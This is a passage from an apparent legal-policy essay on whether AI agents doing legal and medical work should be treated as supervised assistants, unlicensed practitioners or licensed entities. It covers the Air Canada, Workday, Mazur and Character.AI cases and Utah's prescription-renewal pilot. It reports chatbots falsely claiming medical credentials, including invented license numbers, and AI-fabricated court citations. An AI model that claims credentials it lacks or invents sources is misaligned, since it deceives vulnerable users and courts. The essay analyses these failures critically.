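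According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. He called this a remarkable submission. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The correct policy was elsewhere on the website, but Rivers did not expect customers to check one page against another.

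People often cite *Moffatt* for more than it decided. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of a website and did not compare it to an employee, so the decision fits the tool view about as well as the assistant view. The legal scholar Steve Hedley, in an email to other academics (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. But the decision shows that a claim for careless misinformation can succeed when the only loss is money, whereas product liability claims for such losses usually fail.

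*Mobley v. Workday*, a pending American case, comes closer to treating software as someone who does a job. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

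Federal discrimination laws cover employers' agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley argue that Workday was one, because employers had plausibly handed over their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin Gump's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed* notes that she relied heavily on how much the software decided on its own. She also wanted to prevent employers from avoiding liability by buying software to screen out older applicants when a human recruiting firm would be liable for doing the same. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, supported Mobley's argument (Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026)).

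The alleged agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages. Lin did not call the program an agent.

The judge gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and Workday has since argued that the age law does not let job applicants sue over policies that merely have a worse effect on older people (HR Dive). Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March 2026, which Chang (2026) cites in *Algorithm as Agent* for the agency theory. A June 2026 decision on another motion to dismiss was not a final ruling on the merits, as Duane Morris lawyers point out, and no court has found that the software discriminated.

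### Judging conduct without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, propose a way to close the gap left by vicarious liability. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they observe that many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. An AI system has no intentions in the human sense. If courts still require intent, people could avoid liability by having AI do things that would be illegal if a person did them intentionally.

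Ayres and Balkin would have courts apply objective standards to the people and companies that design and use AI. A court can ask whether conduct was reasonable, or presume that someone intended the foreseeable results of an action, without determining what anyone was actually thinking. They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

A court could apply this to the tenant's case in two ways. It could ask whether her law firm was reasonably careful in choosing and checking the AI agent, which is ordinary negligence and leaves the gap open. Or it could ask whether the agent's work was as good as a reasonably careful paralegal's, and hold the firm liable if it was not. The second test seems truer to the principle that replacing a person with AI shouldn't lower the standard, but it is difficult to apply because AI makes different mistakes from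 people. An agent might misread a date that no paralegal would misread, yet catch a defense that most paralegals would miss. A court that sees only the misread date may judge the agent harshly.

### How much supervision is enough

English courts recently had to decide how much of a lawyer's work an unlicensed person may do. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys hired another firm to collect about £50,000 in unpaid fees from Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. The second firm's head of commercial litigation signed the document setting out the claim, but he did not hold a practicing certificate (Skelton, 2026, in *A sigh of relief*).

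In September 2025 a High Court judge, Sir Clive Sheldon, ruled that an unauthorized person could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under a solicitor's supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* says the ruling "sent shockwaves through the legal profession." Firms had delegated such work for years, and conducting litigation without authorization is a crime in England.

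In March 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed the earlier ruling in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others*. The statute forbids unauthorized people to "carry on the conduct of litigation." The judges read "conduct of litigation" as the tasks and "carry on" as directing, controlling and taking responsibility for them. An employee who does the tasks on a solicitor's behalf therefore commits no offense, because the solicitor carries on the litigation. Some tasks need the solicitor's approval in advance. For routine work, regular meetings and checking samples of the work may be enough.

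The judges left the details to regulators, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) filled in many of them in June 2026. In *Effective supervision*, the SRA advises that a supervisor may need some awareness of every file in high-risk work but can check a small sample of standardized, low-risk work. The sample should include files the employee did not ask the supervisor to look at. In one of the guidance's examples, described in Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, the SRA would not consider supervision effective when a solicitor with his own cases reviews ten paralegals' work only every few months.

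This approach suits AI agents fairly well because it depends on who controls the work, not how many steps the assistant performs. But it also rules out supervision in name only. The SRA may act when an unauthorized person is in practice making the substantive decisions, setting the strategy, or dealing with the court as though responsible for the case. Lady Justice Andrews, one of the appeal judges, likewise cautioned that delegation must be genuine (LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026)). If an AI agent chooses which claims to bring, drafts them and files them while a solicitor clicks "approve", the supervision looks much like the nominal kind.

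The SRA's supervision guidance has only a short passage on AI, which calls for appropriate human review and for an authorized person to keep ultimate responsibility. It does not cover how many AI agents one solicitor can supervise. Ten AI agents, unlike ten paralegals, can produce far more work in a day than anyone could read.

### Lawyers who did not check

The best-known failures of supervision involve court papers that cite cases an AI model made up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting such citations and then standing by them. Courts have since become less patient. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring this conduct and removed three lawyers from a case.

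Having more lawyers involved does not guarantee that anyone checks the AI's work. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another large firm, who put it into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong. When a court official asked about two of them, the lawyers sent a corrected brief that still contained AI-generated errors. The official, who wrote that the original brief had almost persuaded him, ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

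England's High Court considered two such cases together in *Ayinde* in June 2025. In one, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court warned that referral to a regulator would usually be appropriate for a lawyer who submits false citations. In *Misuse of AI* (2026), the SRA adds that supervisors may also be in breach if a junior colleague's false citations reach a court without adequate review.

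Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that address AI-fabricated material. It held 2,199 cases in October 2026. Many of the people involved had no lawyer. The figure doesn't measure how common the problem is, because it covers only what courts noticed and nobody knows how many filings involve AI.

These incidents are weaker evidence against the assistant view than they seem. Checking whether a cited case exists takes a minute or two, and most of these lawyers could have done it. Vos says in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026) that lawyers who file false material deserve sanctions whether it came from a trainee or an AI model. The incidents show that many professionals skip an easy check even when their careers depend on it, but how well people catch errors when they do check is a harder question.

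### Reviewers who trust the machine

Experiments on automation bias suggest that human reviewers often fail to catch an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

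Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group with sound advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

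Both studies show that reviewers catch fewer errors than one would hope, even with expertise and time to think. That is a problem for a legal scheme that relies on reviewers to catch them. However, both studies are small, and the researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make. Neither study shows that doctors do worse with AI than without it.

Long-running agents make review harder still. Vos predicts that a judge who receives 1,000 machine-made decisions will end up approving them because of economic and time pressure. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. An agent's later steps also build on its earlier ones, so a reviewer who sees only the finished document may not notice that the agent misread the lease at the start.

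### The moral crumple zone

If review is this unreliable, the supervisor may take the blame for errors she had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and its maker. One of its examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators blamed the operators, who had trusted a light that seemed to show a valve was closed but showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

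A later case partly followed the same pattern. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works.

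Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's Technology and Law Committee, sees the same danger for lawyers after *Mazur*. He compares the lawyer to a fuse, which exists to fail when something goes wrong and does not direct the current. In his view, a lawyer who lacks the time or authority to challenge an AI system isn't exercising professional judgment, even if her name is on the file.

The UK taskforce warned that professionals, including lawyers, could also be liable for not using AI where a competent colleague would have.

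The assistant view can still hold despite this objection if the person who signs shares responsibility with others. Employers decide how many agents each lawyer supervises, and developers decide how an agent reports its work and when it stops. Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. A client benefits from having one professional to complain to, but that professional may need a way to recover any compensation paid to the client from whoever caused the error.

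### Samples, stages and approval gates

Defenders of supervision reply that a supervisor can check a sample of an agent's work instead of reading everything, an approach the *Mazur* judges accepted for routine work. Sampling is good at finding frequent errors but often misses rare ones. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one document out of 100, a supervisor who reads 50 documents at random has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one mistake, and would have to read about 300 to have a 95% chance. These figures assume that she recognizes every mistake she reads, which the mammography study gives little reason to expect.

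Sampling works better when errors repeat. In a fictional case from the SRA's guidance, six paralegals advise homebuyers from a template that nobody updated when the developer changed its standard lease. The supervising partner samples none of their work, and the error goes unnoticed for more than five years. Comparing a few files with the leases would have revealed it. Copies of an AI agent may share a flaw in the same way, so a firm that finds it once can identify every client affected, although this is less help to the tenant whose deadline has already passed.

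Under staged review, a person checks everything the agent does at first, then checks less as the agent builds a track record, as in Utah's prescribing pilots. The contract example in Opinion 512 is a simple version of this. However, the track record applies only to similar work, and the firm may have to go back to checking everything when the developer changes the model.

An approval gate makes the agent stop before steps such as filing a document, paying money or accepting a settlement. This seems the most promising of the three for legal work, where a draft does no harm until someone sends it. It also lets a reviewer concentrate on a few decisions. At the gate before filing, the tenant's lawyer could check the deadline against the court's own rule without rereading the whole file. But if a firm adds a gate at every step, its reviewers will have as much to check as they would with Vos's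 1,000 decisions.

Software can also do some of the checking, such as confirming that each cited case exists, but it should be a different system from the one that produced the work. The SRA has warned lawyers not to trust AI to "judge its own accuracy" (Legal Futures' *SRA*).

The more thoroughly people supervise an AI agent, the less time it saves them. It can still save time, because checking a good draft is usually quicker than writing one.

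### Users with no supervisor

Treating AI agents as supervised assistants helps people much less when they use an agent on their own. Vos believes that practically every litigant now consults an AI model about a legal problem before considering a lawyer. He also reports that his colleagues find many AI-written arguments from people without lawyers better than what such people used to file. If a lawyer had to review the agent's work, the tenant couldn't use the agent unless she could afford a lawyer.

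*Mazur* does not help a tenant who wants an AI agent to handle her case, because the Court of Appeal confirmed that people may conduct their own cases but have no right to delegate that work to an unauthorized third party. In an earlier case, the court had allowed purely mechanical help, such as delivering a document, and asked whether the helper had taken responsibility for anything more. A tenant who reads and files a draft herself is probably still conducting her own case. If an agent chooses the defense and files the response while she is at work, it is less clear who is conducting the case.

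A state could require the company that offers the agent to employ lawyers as supervisors. That would raise the price, and it could face the same objection that defeated TIKD, a company owned by nonlawyers that broke the law in Florida by selling the work of licensed lawyers.

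## The case for treating AI agents as unlicensed practitioners

A tenant who relies on an AI agent instead of a lawyer gets legal advice for which no lawyer is responsible. On the unlicensed-practitioner view, the company offering the agent is breaking the law, just as it would be if it paid unlicensed people to give the same advice by phone. Licensing laws forbid an activity, and supporters see no reason to exempt a company because it uses software to do the work.

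Proponents of treating AI agents as unlicensed practitioners worry mainly that the public carries the risk, because someone who takes advice from a chatbot usually lacks the protections that come with a professional's license. Athni (2026) notes in a medical journal that scholars disagree over whether a system with no fiduciary duty or accountability should fill a doctor's role.

Licensing law also lets a state act early. The tenant can't sue for negligence until she has lost something, but a licensing board can often go to court before anyone gets hurt.

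### A chatbot with a license number

In the best-known case of this kind, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies on May 1, 2026. The company makes Character.AI, the app involved in the *Garcia* lawsuit. Users of the app have created more than 18 million characters for others to talk to.

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry." From a long list of characters, he picked one named Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment.

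The investigator then asked whether Emilie could do the assessment to see if medication might help. Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." The character also claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, to have practiced for seven years and to be registered as a psychiatrist in Britain. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical license number in the state. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

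Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets the board ask for an injunction without showing that anyone was injured. If the court finds unlawful practice, it must order the defendant to stop until licensed. The complaint seeks an order to stop, but no fine or compensation. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced that it also wanted a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case is pending.

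Character Technologies replies that its characters are fiction and that every chat carries a disclaimer. It warns users not to rely on characters for "any type of professional advice" (Michigan Public, 2026). As the law firm Dechert summarizes the company's argument, people can't reasonably rely on something they know is fictional. That would be a good answer to a claim for negligent advice, but it is weaker here because the board doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on Emilie. The company could also point out that an actor who plays a doctor on television isn't practicing medicine, though the actor doesn't respond to a viewer's own symptoms.

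A harder question is whether the company is responsible for a character that one of its users wrote. The law firm Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) considers this a significant open issue. The state accuses the company of "allowing" the character to pose as a doctor, which suggests that the state expects a dispute on this point. But the user wrote only a description, and the company's model generated the claims about a medical school, years in practice and a license number. Comparing the company to a website that only displays other people's posts therefore seems weak.

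### The case after the bankruptcy

The Pennsylvania case has produced no reported ruling, and the defendant, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the app with a bid of more than $32 million and would keep it running. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8. Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing health and safety laws, but if the sale goes through, Pennsylvania may have to add the new owner to its lawsuit.

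Other states have tried to use the sale to get what Pennsylvania wants from its lawsuit. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, dozens of attorneys general sent the court nine conditions for any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that one was the removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine, although the court could still add some when it approves the sale.

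The sale also shows what can happen without a duty of confidentiality. The attorneys general told the court that the company holds users' conversations, including what they disclosed about their mental health. These conversations will pass to the buyer with the app. The company says this lets people keep using their accounts, and that the accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. A psychiatrist's records can also change hands when a practice closes or is sold, but medical privacy law still protects them. Somebody who described their depression to Emilie has to rely mostly on the app's privacy policy and general consumer law.

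### Claiming a license and doing the work

Pennsylvania's complaint accuses the company of practicing medicine and of claiming to be authorized to practice it. The state's law, like Minnesota's, forbids each, so a platform can break it without providing any care, as the law firm Cooley (2026) points out.

Most of the facts in the complaint concern the chatbot's claim to be licensed. The chatbot mentioned depression and said it could do an assessment, but the complaint does not describe an assessment, a treatment plan or a prescription. The Shapiro Administration later described the chatbot as "dispensing medical advice" within minutes, which goes further than the conversation in the complaint.

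It is easy to prove that a license number is false, and a company can fairly easily block its characters from claiming licenses without changing what else they say. If the judge instead found that the app had practiced medicine, the company would have to decide what a character may say to someone who is sad and tired all the time.

A month after Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the nonprofit news organization Spotlight PA tested how common false credentials are among chatbots. A reporter gave made-up symptoms to ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and asked for a diagnosis (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*). Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers. On Talkie, a ready-made character called Dr. Jenna, with more than 37,000 "connectors," suggested that the symptoms might come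 from depression.

Some of the five results are more serious than others. The Replika character first said it couldn't give advice and told the reporter to see a health care provider. It produced a license number only after the reporter told the character it was a doctor. A user who has just told a chatbot to play a doctor is unlikely to believe it is one. Someone who finds Dr. Jenna through a search is easier to mislead, and the same was true on Character.AI. The news site 404 Media got similar answers from therapy characters on Meta's AI Studio, including one that invited the reporter to check its license number with a state board.

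ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed when Spotlight PA tried the same thing. Laws against false credentials therefore mostly affect role-playing sites. Far more people use general-purpose models for medical questions, and those models can discuss a user's symptoms in detail without breaking such laws.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice

A licensing case against OpenAI would need to focus on the work ChatGPT did. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. In another lawsuit, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues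 OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). No court has found that ChatGPT practiced medicine. The insurer in *Nippon Life* makes a similar accusation about court papers ChatGPT drafted.

Facts like the pastor's could also support a product liability claim of the kind in the *Winters* complaint. One advantage of the licensing theory for a plaintiff is that he wouldn't have to propose a better design for the model. But he would still have to show that the advice caused his injury, and a missing license doesn't prove that.

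In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralyzed after an unlicensed chiropractor treated her. New York's highest court held that jurors could not infer negligence from the lack of a license and had to decide whether the treatment fell below the standard of a qualified practitioner. The state legislature later changed the rule so that unlicensed medical practice counts as initial evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. A similar rule for chatbots would make a licensing violation much more useful to injured people who sue.

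### Statutes written for AI

The law Pennsylvania is applying to AI was written for people. Since 2025, several states have passed laws that mention AI. These laws differ in whether they forbid AI from claiming to be licensed, from doing work that requires a license, or both.

Nevada and Illinois acted first, both with laws on mental health care. Nevada's 2025 law bars companies from offering an AI system specifically programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. It also bars them from claiming that their systems can provide such care. The Illinois law reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and notes but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions on its own.

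The Illinois rule is stricter than the assistant view because a therapist there can't let an AI agent talk with a client, even if she reads the whole conversation afterward. The law exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy, so a general-purpose chatbot might still be able to support a distressed user. Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" leaves a similar gap. Both laws seem better suited to apps sold as therapists than to ChatGPT.

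By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots, including Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*).

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, regulates credentials by forbidding AI developers and deployers to use terms that imply a licensed human is providing health advice or care. The state's health licensing boards enforce it, and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation. An AI system can comply by being clear about what it is. California's attorney general interprets the older law more broadly, stating in a January 2025 advisory that only humans can hold a medical license in the state.

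Delaware's 2026 law goes furthest. It bars a "nonhuman entity," including an AI agent, from practicing medicine and from using titles such as "doctor" and "registered nurse." It also bars such entities from receiving a license, which rules out the proposal to give AI agents their own licenses in health care.

New York's bill, S7263, covers more professions. As introduced, it would have made a chatbot's operator liable if the chatbot gave a "substantive response, information, or advice", in law as well as medicine, that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. The state Senate passed an amended version on May 26, 2026, and sent it to the Assembly. To become law, it needs the Assembly's approval before the session ends on December 31, and then the governor's signature. Operators could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, so the Texas solution to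 the Quicken dispute would not work in New York.

Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the CHATBOT Act in Congress in March 2026. According to Alston & Bird, the bill would ban implying that a chatbot holds a license in fields such as health care, law, accounting, tax and insurance.

| Law or bill | Claiming to be licensed or qualified | Doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act | Forbidden | Forbidden |
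| Nevada's therapy law | Forbidden for mental health care | Forbidden for systems programmed to do it |
| Illinois's therapy law | Forbidden for therapy | Forbidden for therapy |
| California's AB 489 | Forbidden for health care | Not covered |
| Delaware's law | Forbidden for health care | Forbidden for medicine |
| New York's S7263 (bill) | Forbidden | Forbidden in many professions |
| Federal CHATBOT Act (bill) | Forbidden in many professions | Not covered |

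These state laws may not all last. Under a December 2025 executive order, federal agencies must challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's preference for light regulation. Cooley expects the laws' survival to depend on those challenges and on Congress.

### What a violation costs

An injunction is the usual remedy for unlicensed practice. It could require an AI company to do anything from filtering license numbers to leaving the state. It protects future users but does not compensate past ones.

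Legislatures can add fines. Illinois allows up to $10,000 per violation and Nevada up to $15,000. New York's bill would allow up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year. A fine that large would bankrupt many startups but have little effect on OpenAI's finances.

A court can also make an unlicensed practitioner refund the fees, as one did in the Ziinet case, and Missouri triples the amount. This remedy made sense for LegalZoom's $121.95 will. But Character.AI's basic version is free and its subscription costs $9.99 a month, so even triple a year's fees would be about $360, presumably much less than the pastor's medical bills.

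Unlicensed practice is often a crime too, and practicing medicine without a license is a felony in New York. But a state can't jail a company, and prosecutors showed little interest in such cases even when the defendants were people. A conviction might also require proof that managers knew what answers the system was giving users.

Private lawsuits do the most for injured users, but legislatures are reluctant to allow them. New York's bill originally let users sue, but the amended version leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The federal bill would let both affected people and the FTC sue. Where only the state can sue, the tenant with the missed deadline depends on an official to bring a case, and any fine would normally go to the state.

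### Where advice begins

Critics object that a ban on unlicensed practice is too vague for a company to follow. Pennsylvania defines medicine partly by its goals of curing disease and preserving health. Read literally, that definition could include an app that suggests a walk after dinner. Cooley advises companies to distinguish generic tips on managing stress from asking about symptoms, offering a diagnosis or recommending treatment. But a chatbot nearly always needs to ask about symptoms to give a useful answer about a headache. Asking whether the headache came on suddenly may be the safest thing it can do, because a sudden, severe headache can be an emergency.

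Supporters reply that vague boundaries have never stopped courts from applying these laws to people. Missouri's supreme court ruled for the two family planning nurses without drawing a general line between nursing and medicine. They add that most disputes wouldn't be close. For example, a system that tells a user which drug to take and how much is doing a doctor's job by any definition.

This reply overlooks a difference in scale. Brumbaugh could change how she dealt with customers after a court told her what the law allowed. An AI company has to choose a policy in advance for millions of conversations under 50 states' laws, and the easiest way to be safe is to refuse anything that sounds medical or legal. Laws against false credentials avoid most of this problem because a company knows whether its system is claiming to be a psychiatrist. Free-speech law may also limit how much advice a state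 can forbid, although a federal appeals court has upheld New Jersey's license requirement for doctors who treat patients there by video (Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*).

### Whom the ban protects

The lawsuits over legal forms and the dispute over teeth whitening are good reasons to suspect the professions' motives. A ban on AI therapy protects therapists' incomes as well as their patients. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include many therapists, supported that state's ban.

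The recent enforcement looks somewhat different. A medical board is the plaintiff in Pennsylvania, but the governor's administration is running the campaign, through a 12-member task force and a public complaint form. The attorneys general in the bankruptcy case are mostly elected officials and don't compete with chatbots for patients. Their demand that characters stop posing as doctors would also leave an honest competitor free to operate. The suspicion is more justified when a law forbids the work itself, even if the system does it well and is clearly labeled as software.

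### People with nobody else to ask

More than 100 million Americans live in areas that the federal government classifies as short of mental health professionals. For many of them, a ban on AI therapy would take away the chatbot without providing a therapist. Similarly, the tenant was never going to hire a lawyer, so if the agent's draft is better than what she would have written alone, forbidding it makes her worse off.

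Supporters of the ban answer that she is also the person least able to notice a mistake or recover from one. A wealthy client can show the agent's draft to a lawyer and pay for an appeal if it fails. They add that letting poor people use unlicensed advisers while everyone else gets licensed ones would create a lower standard of care and reduce the pressure to provide a better one.

The first reply is a good reason to insist on quality, but it justifies a ban only if using the agent does more harm than having no help. Showing that takes evidence about each kind of work, which the usual lawsuit for unlicensed practice doesn't require. Under the second reply, people who need help now would go without it for the sake of a reform that may never come. A state can leave fewer people without help by forbidding only the riskiest tasks, or by letting some companies operate on agreed terms. Utah has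 made such an agreement for ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot, under a state law that relaxes rules for companies that accept certain conditions.

### Models that anyone can run

Enforcement is easiest against a company with a well-known product and a known address. But anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning a trained model that its developer has published, and run it on their own computer. If the tenant does this, no company is practicing law for her, and she is probably representing herself, as she would be if she used a law book. A state could try to sue the developer, but the developer gave her no advice and may be in another country.

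General-purpose models raise a different problem because their makers don't market them for any one profession. A regulator could order ChatGPT to stop giving medical advice in Pennsylvania, but some users would switch to a smaller service that had attracted less attention. In Spotlight PA's test, only the smaller services invented license numbers. A strict ban that only large companies obey could therefore push people toward worse advice.

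Supporters can fairly say that no licensing law catches everyone, and that states prosecute fake doctors anyway. Chatbots are also easier to investigate than people in some ways. Pennsylvania's investigator needed a free account and a few questions, and Spotlight PA's reporter could repeat the test on other sites. A state could run such tests automatically every week and warn a company before suing it. This would work well for false credentials, but tests for unlicensed advice would be harder to automate because someone would first have to decide which answers count as unlicensed advice.

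A human practitioner who loses such a case can study, pass the exams and return to practice. Pennsylvania's statute allows for this by keeping the injunction in place "unless and until" the defendant obtains a license. Character Technologies has no exam to take, and Delaware's legislature has ruled out that route for AI agents.

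## The case for licensing AI agents or the firms that run them

Utah's approach is nearly the opposite of Delaware's. It lets a few companies use AI agents to renew or write prescriptions on agreed conditions, and it can withdraw permission at any time. Supporters of the own-license view want a permanent version of this. They argue that a ban leaves people who can't get a professional with nobody to ask, and that no supervisor can read everything a fast agent produces. If an agent is going to do a professional's work without review, they want a regulator to test it first, restrict it to certain tasks, monitor the results and suspend it if it does badly.

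### Who would hold the license

A regulator could license the AI system itself, testing it much as it would test a new doctor and authorizing it for particular tasks. A program can't own a license or attend a hearing, so in practice the developer would hold the license.

A regulator could instead license the firm, as the SEC registers robo-advisers. The firm would choose its own software and be responsible for it. The regulator would inspect the firm's controls and might never test the software.

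The design that needs the least new law has a named professional vouch for the agent under an existing license. Unlike an ordinary supervisor, the professional approves the agent's protocol in advance and may never see most of the cases. Doctors in Missouri did something similar when they wrote standing orders for family planning nurses, though the nurses were also licensed.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

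Doctronic offers free health chats with an AI system and $39 video visits with doctors. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with Utah's Division of Professional Licensing and its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, a program that suspends some rules for named firms, subject to conditions and monitoring. The prescription renewal service opened to patients in early 2026, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the price at $4 a renewal.

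Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, sets the terms. It lets Doctronic's system renew about 190 medications, such as lisinopril for high blood pressure, metformin for diabetes and sertraline for depression, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

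A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. She then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medications and changes in her health. The system must send the case to a Utah-licensed doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or if her answers conflict. She can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also send the renewal to a doctor.

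Human review decreases as the pilot goes on. Utah's later agreement with Nolla Health, which covers new acne prescriptions, works the same way with smaller numbers.

| Pilot | A doctor approves each prescription first | A doctor reviews each one afterward | Doctors check a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
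| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly |

The state later tightened Doctronic's first phase. Each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the next phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the original rule, Doctronic could have qualified to renew blood thinners without prior approval after doctors had checked mostly blood pressure prescriptions.

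### What Utah waived

Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce the law against unlicensed practice when Doctronic's system renews prescriptions under the agreement. The state says that such an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession." This distinction makes it easier for the state to stop a dangerous system than a dangerous doctor, because Utah can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, while a doctor normally gets a hearing before losing a license.

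Every prescription also carries the name of a licensed doctor. The state's FAQ describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched," but that is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement. In that agreement, the division promised not to discipline a doctor for unprofessional conduct solely for being the named prescriber, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

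This promise is fair to a doctor who never saw the case and avoids making her a moral crumple zone. But it also removes much of the reason for requiring a license holder, because the pharmacy gets a doctor's name with little of the threat of discipline that normally gives the name its value.

The agreement left patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, on the grounds that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment.

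The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its own terms to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. Companies in the sandbox must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves, before they enroll a patient. Self-insurance is a weak guarantee from a startup, because a company that runs out of money can't pay claims.

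### The medical board asks for a halt

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the Doctronic pilot only after it was running. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, because people could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

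The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The doctor's approval answered the immediate worry, but not the worry about later phases, when the system would act before anyone checked its decisions.

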